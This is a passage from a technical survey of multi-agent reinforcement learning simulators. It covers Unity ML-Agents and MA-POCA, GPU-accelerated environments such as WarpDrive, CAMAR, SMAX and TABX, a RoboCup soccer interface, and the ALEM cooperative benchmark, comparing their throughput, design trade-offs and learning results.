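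Even in Basic, a trivial Unity environment where the agent only moves left or right along a line, each step takes almost 60 times as long as a step on Griddly's smallest board. The two tests probably used different computers, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Much of the time presumably goes into running the Unity engine and passing messages between Unity and Python.

### Rewarding agents that are no longer there

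In many team games, some agents leave before the end. If an agent dies so that its team can win, it never receives the later reward, so with an ordinary learning algorithm it learns to avoid the sacrifice. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) call this the *posthumous credit assignment* problem in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They developed MA-POCA at Unity to address it, and ML-Agents has included the method since March 2021.

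The usual solution is to keep each dead agent in the data as a placeholder, known as an *absorbing state*, until the whole team finishes. SMAC, for example, fills a dead unit's observation with zeros. The network then needs inputs for the largest possible team and has to learn to ignore the placeholders, and the software has to store and send data for agents that no longer do anything. Zeros for dead agents also made training unstable for the organisers of the 2023 Neural MMO competition.

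Cohen and colleagues first tested this on a simple task with no agents. A network had to calculate the average of up to ten numbers, with zeros in place of any missing ones. The more numbers could be missing, the longer it took to learn. A network with attention, which received only the numbers that were present, learned much faster. But it averages its internal results just before the output, so its design was particularly well suited to this task.

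MA-POCA uses the same kind of attention network in centralised training with decentralised execution:

1. A first network, V, estimates the team's future reward from the observations of the agents that are still active.
2. The algorithm trains V towards a target y. In its simplest form, this is the team's reward r plus the discounted estimate for the next step, based on whichever agents are active then.
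3. For each agent j, a second network estimates a baseline bⱼ. This is the return to expect given what all the agents observe and what the others do, but without knowing agent j's own action.
4. The difference between the two shows whether agent j's action helped:

y = r + γV(next observations of the active agents)

Aⱼ = y − bⱼ

If Aⱼ is positive, agent j becomes more likely to repeat the action. Suppose a team's expected return is 0.5 before one agent decides whether to sacrifice itself, and the survivors' expected return is 0.9 if it does. Ignoring discounting, Aⱼ is 0.4, so the agent learns to sacrifice itself even though it will not be there for the reward. The method also works when new agents appear during an episode, because V accepts any number of agents.

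MA-POCA is a modified version of COMA, the actor-critic method that did poorly on SMAC. Cohen and colleagues compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trained each agent using only its own observations, and with a version of COMA that used placeholders. They ran each method ten times on four tasks.

| Task | Agents | Goal | MA-POCA compared with COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Push Block | 3 | Push blocks to a target area; the largest need all three agents | Learned slightly faster |
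| Simple Spread | 3 | Cover three targets without colliding | Learned slightly faster |
| Baton Pass | 1 at first | Collect an orb, then press a button that creates the next agent | Learned much faster |
| Dungeon Escape | 5 | One agent dies killing a dragon, and another takes its key to the exit | Learned much faster |

PPO did not find the best strategy in any of the tasks. In Dungeon Escape, its agents used the key when they saw it but did not learn to kill the dragon that held it. They escaped about half the time, when one of them ran into the dragon by accident. Their results got worse during training, probably because each agent learned to keep away from the dragon and wait for another to die.

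COMA eventually learned the best strategy in both tasks where agents appear or die, but MA-POCA learned it faster. How much of that speed came from removing the placeholders is less clear, because MA-POCA also replaced COMA's ordinary network with attention. The small gains in the first two tasks suggest that attention alone does not explain the large gains in these two, but a version with both attention and placeholders would have been a better test.

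Units die in nearly every SMAC battle, and results there would have allowed a comparison with QMIX, but Cohen and colleagues built their own environments, saying that existing ones lacked agents that die or appear. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of agents, which would limit team size in practice, although they describe the method as able to handle any number of agents.

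Anyone repeating early experiments should check the toolkit version. According to Unity's *Changelog* (2026), a January 2022 release fixed a bug that could keep agents from receiving all the final states of teammates that had left, information that MA-POCA depends on.

### A general platform and its price

Juliani and colleagues divide simulators into single environments, collections of environments, platforms for one kind of task and general platforms. They put Malmo and DeepMind Lab in the third group, where Griddly would also belong. Unity with ML-Agents is their only example of a general platform, though they say other game engines could become one with similar tools. They argue that such a platform can in principle represent any environment AI researchers might want, along all four of their axes of complexity.

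Obstacle Tower, a single-agent game made with Unity, shows that this approach can produce a challenging game, but one that runs slowly. It has 100 randomly generated floors of puzzles, enemies and obstacles. After 20 million steps of training, standard agents cleared five floors on average. People who had played for only five minutes cleared 15, and the winner of a six-month contest reached 19.4. Küttler and colleagues measured the game's speed at 60 steps per second on a laptop, so 20 million steps would take one copy nearly four days.

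Juliani and colleagues acknowledge that Unity adds overhead when researchers run many copies, and that it needs more memory than an Atari game. Researchers can reduce the overhead by turning off rendering when agents don't need images. Simulations can then run at up to 100 times real time, according to the paper, but the speed depends on the scene and the computer. The engine still has to calculate collisions, and it can skip only some of that work if the designer wants accurate physics.

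Realistic simulators also compete with the neural networks for the same processors. *Unified Distributed Environment* (La, Muralidhara and colleagues, 2022) proposes moving the simulation to a separate machine. On three simple control tasks, agents learned as well with a remote simulation as with a local one. The paper does not report how much time this saved, and its software did not yet support Unity.

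ML-Agents also demands effort from its users. Haubold and Linke (2023), in *An Architecture for Unattended Containerized (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Webots*, point out that users have to know Unity and C#, because they define the agents and rewards inside the virtual world. For their own work on a wheeled robot, Haubold and Linke chose another simulator, Webots, and kept these definitions in Python so that one world could serve several tasks. They concede that ML-Agents had already solved many of the problems they faced, including how to run several simulations at once.

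Juliani and colleagues are probably right that Unity can represent more kinds of environment than any other platform in this comparison, but those environments are not necessarily all practical to train in. A game with a few agents that push, climb or use cameras makes good use of the engine, while a grid game with hundreds of agents would use almost none of the engine's features and still incur its overhead.

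### Upkeep and use in 2025 and 2026

ML-Agents is still in active development. Unity's package registry lists six releases between August 2025 and July 2026, the latest being version 4.1.0. Most of the changes fix bugs or keep the toolkit compatible with newer software. The changelog lists no new built-in learning algorithm since MA-POCA in 2021, but since 2022 users have been able to add their own. The toolkit supports PettingZoo, the interface that MAgent2 uses, so researchers can use the same software to train agents in ML-Agents and MAgent2.

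According to Unity's README, the toolkit has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The Unity engine is a commercial product, and users cannot freely change its code. They write the whole game, so they have more control than researchers who work with StarCraft II or Minecraft, but they still depend on Unity for the software that runs it.

Both game developers and researchers use ML-Agents. In the discussion under maryam_zia's *ML-Agents 4.0.0 is now available!*, one user describes a test with 512 training areas running at once, far more than the 12 platforms in 3D Ball. On a Mac, choosing actions took five to seven times as long in the new version as in an older one, but the user found no slowdown on a Windows computer with an Nvidia card. Researchers also still cite MA-POCA, as in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of cooperative agents.

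Griddly seems to have had much less attention recently. Its latest documentation has a 2022 copyright notice and still describes the OpenAI Gym interface. Haubold and Linke noted in 2023 that Gym was no longer maintained and that development had moved to its successor, Gymnasium. ML-Agents switched to Gymnasium in version 4.1.0. Griddly's text files should remain readable for a long time, but anyone starting a project with it in 2026 may have to install older packages or write an adapter for current training software.

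## Rewriting environments to run on graphics processors

ML-Agents runs the game and the learning algorithm as two separate programs, and most of the other environments divide the work similarly. The simulation runs on the central processor (CPU), while the neural networks run on a graphics processor (GPU). At every step, the training software copies observations to the GPU and actions back to the CPU, and each processor spends part of its time waiting for the other. A CPU also has relatively few cores, whereas a GPU can do thousands of small calculations at once.

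Researchers have therefore rewritten some environments so that thousands of copies run on the same GPU as the learning algorithm. This can raise throughput greatly, but only some kinds of game suit the hardware, and the new version is often simpler than the game it replaces.

### One thread for each agent

*WarpDrive* (2021) presents a framework from Salesforce Research that keeps the whole training cycle on one GPU. A GPU program consists of many *threads*, small sequences of instructions that run in parallel, and programmers group the threads into blocks. WarpDrive gives each world its own block and each agent its own thread. It copies the starting state of the worlds to the card once and then works as follows:

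1. The policy network computes the probability of each action for every agent in every world.
2. Each agent's thread draws an action from these probabilities.
3. The threads carry out the actions and write the new observations and rewards over the old ones.
4. The learning algorithm reads its training data from the same memory.
5. When an episode ends, WarpDrive resets that world while the others carry on.

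The CPU still starts each operation, but the data stay on the card.

The simplest test is a game of tag on a grid, in which taggers chase runners and every agent can move one square or stand still. One A100 card ran 2,000 copies of the game. The table gives totals for all the copies and counts each training iteration as one environment step.

| Steps per second | 5 agents per world | 1,000 agents per world |
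|---|---|---|
| Simulation only, environment steps | 9.8 million | 2.9 million |
| Simulation only, agent-steps | 49 million | 2.9 billion |
| With training, environment steps | 1.3 million | 0.58 million |
| With training, agent-steps | 6.5 million | 580 million |

With 200 times as many agents, the simulation ran 30 percent as many environment steps per second, which amounted to 59 times as many agent-steps. Two thousand worlds of five agents probably left much of the graphics card idle, because they need only 10,000 threads.

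The table also shows that simulation was no longer the slowest part of training. It took about 13 percent of the time per training step with 5 agents and 20 percent with 1,000, so even an infinitely fast simulator would have sped up training by only 15 to 25 percent.

The GPU's advantage over a CPU depends on how much work can be done in parallel. In a version of tag with continuous movement, training with 60 worlds of 12 agents was only five times as fast on the GPU as on a machine with 16 CPUs. In a more complicated simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic, with 52 agents representing the US states, Washington D.C. and the federal government, 60 worlds ran 24 times as fast.

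### Arrays, branches, compilers and memory

GPU programs work best when the size of every array is known in advance. If agents can die or new ones can appear, the program must reserve space for the largest possible number and mark the unused slots. The battle simulator *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) fills up smaller armies with disabled units. The navigation environment *CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2025) limits each agent's observation to a fixed number of nearby objects. The learning algorithm MA-POCA is designed to avoid placeholders for inactive agents, but a GPU simulator may still need them.

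Rules with many exceptions can also slow a GPU down. GPU threads run in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction at the same time. If some threads in a group need one rule and the rest need another, the group has to run both. Many newer environments use JAX, a Google library that compiles Python programs for GPUs. When a JAX program simulates many worlds together, it usually computes both outcomes of a condition for every world and keeps the one that applies. In a straightforward JAX version of NetHack, the rule about greased armour would take time at every step, whether or not a kraken was nearby.

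JAX also compiles a program for particular array sizes and settings, so changing the scenario can require recompiling. Recompiling matters little if agents play the same battle for hours, but it can take up much of the total time if they face a new one every few minutes.

Finally, the worlds, the network and the training data all have to fit in the GPU's memory. In the continuous version of tag, an A100 could not train on 2,000 worlds with more than 45 agents each. Researchers can run fewer worlds to make room for more agents, but they then lose some of the parallelism that makes the GPU fast.

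Writing for a GPU also takes more effort. *WarpDrive* uses CUDA C, a language for Nvidia's cards, partly because complicated interactions between agents are hard to express in JAX's style of programming. CUDA C programs take longer to write and test than Python ones because programmers have to manage threads and memory themselves. WarpDrive therefore includes a tool that runs Python and GPU versions of the same environment and checks that their observations and rewards match at every step. This tests a rewrite more strictly than comparing final scores, but it only works if the two versions are meant to be identical.

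### Adding agents to one world

CAMAR shows how throughput can change as a world gets more crowded. Its agents are discs that push themselves across a flat map to their goals while avoiding obstacles and each other. Pshenitsyn and colleagues measured environment steps per second for several GPU environments. The table shows their results converted to millions of agent-steps per second.

| Agents per world | CAMAR | SMAX (battles) | JaxNav (navigation) | Particle world with 1,120 obstacles |
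|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 19 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 1.6 | 26 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 1.6 | 19 | too slow | 0.62 |
| 128 | 1.7 | 13 | too slow | 0.99 |

The paper does not name the hardware used for this comparison, but the CAMAR figures match those from its main tests, which ran 2,000 worlds on one H100.

CAMAR's throughput in agent-steps hardly changes as agents are added. Each agent checks its distance to about 1,120 obstacles as well as to the other agents, so going from 4 agents to 128 adds only about 11 percent to the number of checks per agent. SMAX gets faster up to 32 agents, presumably because they fill idle parts of the graphics processor, and then slows down as interactions between agents dominate the computation. In the particle world, a simple two-dimensional environment, the obstacles seem to account for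 most of the computation, so adding agents increases it very little. CAMAR is nearly 30 times as fast as the particle world with 4 agents but less than twice as fast with 128, so a comparison at a single agent count can be very misleading.

CAMAR is fast partly because it represents every object as a circle. A wall is a row of small circles, and agents observe the direction and distance of nearby objects without tracing rays to check what blocks their view. The supplied maps have no moving obstacles, and agents cannot send messages. In the largest test, 800 agents shared a world with 4,160 obstacles at about 1,400 environment steps per second, or 1.1 million agent-steps per second.

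The learning experiments used only 8 or 32 agents. They took about 1,000 hours on one H100, although simulating all the steps at CAMAR's full speed would have taken less than 70 hours. Neural networks and path planning presumably took most of the remaining time.

A GPU reaches its limit sooner when the physics is more detailed. Peterson, Allred and colleagues (2025), in *HARL-A*, trained opposing teams of robots in IsaacLab, Nvidia's physics simulator for GPUs. In a sumo game with two four-legged robots and two wheeled rovers, throughput on RTX PRO 6000 GPUs levelled off at about 5,000 parallel worlds, or 20,000 robots. With one robot per world, throughput was still rising beyond 10,000 worlds. Peterson and colleagues conclude that the limit depends on the total number of robots on the GPU, so larger teams reduce the number of worlds that can usefully run in parallel.

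The physics affected what the robots learned. Rovers attacked the legs of the four-legged robots, which used their limbs to drag rovers out of the ring. HARL-A was built for IsaacLab from the start and currently includes only one main learning algorithm, so it provides no evidence on whether rewriting an environment changes how algorithms rank.

### How close is SMAX to StarCraft?

SMAX is part of JaxMARL, a collection of multi-agent environments and algorithms in JAX. It imitates the battles of SMACv2 without running StarCraft II, so researchers don't need the slow commercial engine or Blizzard's licence. It also lets agents use continuous actions.

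In return, SMAX gives up the game's exact combat rules and replaces the built-in opponent with a simple script. Its battles take place in open space, so it cannot reproduce battles that depend on a narrow passage, such as corridor.

TABX adds lava that hurts units, swamps that slow them down and bushes that hide them. An agent sees only a fan-shaped area in front of it and has to turn towards an enemy to hit it, whereas in SMAX it can choose a target within range. Lee and colleagues avoid recompiling by passing unit strength, terrain and opponent skill to the program as data at the start of each battle.

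TABX was much faster than SMAX across 100 random scenarios, with compile time included. When the scenario stayed the same, most of this advantage disappeared, and SMAX was faster with large teams and few parallel worlds. TABX therefore saves time mainly by not recompiling when the scenario changes, since its rules take more computation than SMAX's.

Lee and colleagues also recreated three SMAX battles in TABX, matching the units and their actions as closely as they could, but the learning curves still differed. MAPPO and its independent version, IPPO, generally did worse in the TABX versions. In 5m_vs_6m, they did worse at first but overtook their SMAX results after about two million steps.

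We can't tell from this comparison whether algorithms rank the same way in SMAX and StarCraft II, because it leaves out the original game. There is good reason for caution, since the gap between MAPPO and IPPO varies a great deal between environments. The two performed almost the same on SMACv2. On CAMAR's maps with random obstacles, 83 percent of MAPPO's agents reached their goals, compared with 41 percent of IPPO's. In TABX, IPPO did better in three of eight scenarios, but in the ribbon scenario MAPPO eventually won nearly every battle while IPPO continued to perform poorly.

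Lee and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation for some of these differences. During training, MAPPO's value network receives information about the whole battle, which helps when enemies are out of sight but may be a distraction when each agent can already see what it needs. If so, a rewrite that changes what agents can see could also change which algorithm performs best. The 2025 and 2026 studies that questioned SMACv2 as a test of cooperation used SMAX, so their results need checking in the original game.

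An imperfect imitation of StarCraft II is still useful for trying out ideas. On one RTX PRO 6000, training on a TABX scenario for 20 or 30 million environment steps took 7 to 13 minutes with MAPPO and 24 to 57 minutes with QMIX. A run in the original SMAC took 8 to 16 hours on a much older card. Researchers could do most of their experiments in the imitation and confirm the important ones in StarCraft II.

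### Hide and Seek without MuJoCo

Madrona runs the fast version of Hide and Seek, which is harder to simulate than tag because solid objects have to collide. It simulates many worlds together on the GPU and uses its own physics code instead of MuJoCo. OpenAI's agents needed 31.7 billion environment steps to reach the fourth stage of strategy. If Madrona's 1.9 million steps per second are environment steps, one GPU could simulate that many in under five hours, not counting time spent on the neural networks.

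Agents may not learn the same strategies in a faster rewrite. Seekers learned to ride on boxes because of how OpenAI's movement rule worked in MuJoCo. A version with slightly different rules for grabbing, pushing or contact could lose the last two stages or create new loopholes. The earlier stages, which depend on shelters and ramps, are more likely to survive such changes. OpenAI trained all its competing agents with one learning algorithm, so the original provides no ranking of learning algorithms to compare with a rewrite's.

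### Fast code on an ordinary processor

An environment can be fast without running on a GPU. PufferLib, Suarez's training library, uses environments written in C that run on the CPU. One CPU core simulates Neural MMO 3 faster than a GPU can train on it, so moving the game to the GPU would gain little and would leave less GPU time for training the network.

Copying data between the CPU and the graphics card is also manageable at a million observations per second. If each observation held 845 numbers, as in MAgent's battle game, the data would come to 3.4 gigabytes per second, well within what the connection to a modern card can carry. At the 2.9 billion agent-steps per second of WarpDrive's tag game, observations of that size would come to nearly 10 terabytes per second, which no such connection could handle.

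C programs on a CPU can also handle special rules, varying numbers of objects and new scenarios without the restrictions of a GPU. PufferLib's approach is therefore attractive for games with rich rules, while GPU simulation suits simple worlds with huge numbers of agents or physics that the GPU can calculate in parallel.

A C version can still differ from the original. Neural MMO 3 keeps the main game systems, but the winning entries of the 2023 competition were trained in the Python version and may rank differently in the C version.

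### Keeping the original soccer simulator

*R2D-RL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps an established simulator and builds a connection to it. The simulator comes from RoboCup's two-dimensional soccer league, where teams have competed for decades, and it includes full match rules and strong scripted players. It runs a separate program for each of the 22 players, plus a server, a coach and a trainer. In competition, the match continues even if a player's command arrives late.

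Learning requires each action to lead to a known result, so R2D-RL makes the match wait for the learning algorithm. The player programs place their observations in shared memory, the algorithm writes back an action for each player, and the server continues only when every program has collected its action.

On one AMD EPYC 7542 processor with 32 cores, 12 matches ran at a combined 436 joint steps per second. Each joint step includes one action from each of the 11 learning players, so this is about 4,800 agent-steps per second. The other 11 players followed a script. Each match ran at less than four times its normal speed. At this rate, a billion joint steps would take nearly a month, even with agents that choose actions at random and need no neural network. Training reduced the combined speed to between 133 and 330 joint steps per second.

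After 30 million steps, the agents still lost heavily to HELIOS-base, a widely used scripted team:

| Team | Average goal difference per match |
|---|---|
| IPPO | −12.7 |
| MAPPO | −12.8 |
| Random choice among sensible actions | −19.5 |
| QMIX | −22.8 |
| HELIOS-base against itself | 0.0 |

MAPPO scored two goals in 150 matches and IPPO scored three, so they improved on random play almost entirely by conceding fewer goals. The agents could also choose ready-made actions such as passing and shooting, which HELIOS-base carried out for them. Without the original software, Qin and colleagues would have had neither these actions nor an opponent they could use to measure how much the agents still need to improve.

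The researchers kept the official simulator but switched off the wind and the random errors in players' vision and movement, relaxed the limits on stamina, and removed the time limit for choosing an action. An agent trained this way might have trouble in a real RoboCup match.

### ALEM: a cooperative world built for the GPU

ALEM is a new game designed for the GPU from the start. It builds on Craftax, a single-agent survival game written in JAX that borrows from Minecraft and NetHack. It also builds on Craftax-Coop, which turned Craftax into a team game with fixed roles. In the tests by Tessera and colleagues, teams of three explored, traded, crafted tools, built structures and fought monsters.

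ALEM adds tasks that require agents to work together. In each new world, the program randomly selects which rocks, building sites and monsters need several agents. Some require all of them to act in the same step, while others let one agent start a task and another finish it within a short time. Agents have specialities. On the hardest setting, an agent succeeds only 10 percent of the time at a specialised action outside its role.

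Training for a billion environment steps takes less than two days on one GPU. That is at least 5,800 environment steps per second, including the time for learning, or 17,000 agent-steps per second for a team of three.

Tessera and colleagues compared trained agents with 13 language models that had never trained on the game. The language models received written rules and could send messages and keep notes. The table shows the percentage of the available reward that teams earned on the hardest setting.

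| Team | Ordinary tasks | Cooperative tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Trained agents, 100 million steps | 12.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained agents, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Three people, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

The human players, who all co-wrote the paper, used only 455 of the 10,000 steps allowed. They knew the game well, and a single session is weak evidence of how people usually do, but it shows that much higher scores are possible.

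GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as Gemini on ordinary tasks but much worse on cooperative ones, so skill at the game did not guarantee teamwork. Without messages, Gemini's cooperative score dropped from 17.5 to 5.3 percent, while its score on ordinary tasks changed much less. Gemini often used messages to tell teammates what to do and when. Teams of three different models scored an average of 3.3 percentage points lower on cooperative tasks than the same models did when teamed with copies of themselves. There were only six such mixed teams, so this is early evidence.

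The language models' scores depended heavily on their instructions. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 0.7 percent on cooperative tasks when given only the rules of Craftax, and 8.8 percent when also given ALEM's rules for cooperation and hints about what each target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 date from the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better.

A fast simulator helps the trained agents most here. Training on ten times as much experience tripled their cooperative score, and few groups could have run that experiment in a slow environment. But the agents still earned nothing from cooperative building, which requires many preparatory steps before the team can act together. Even after three billion steps, the best trained agents earned only 18 percent of the total reward. As in NetHack, the language models gain little from a fast game, and the cost of running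 them limited Gemini and GPT-5.4 to ten games per difficulty level.
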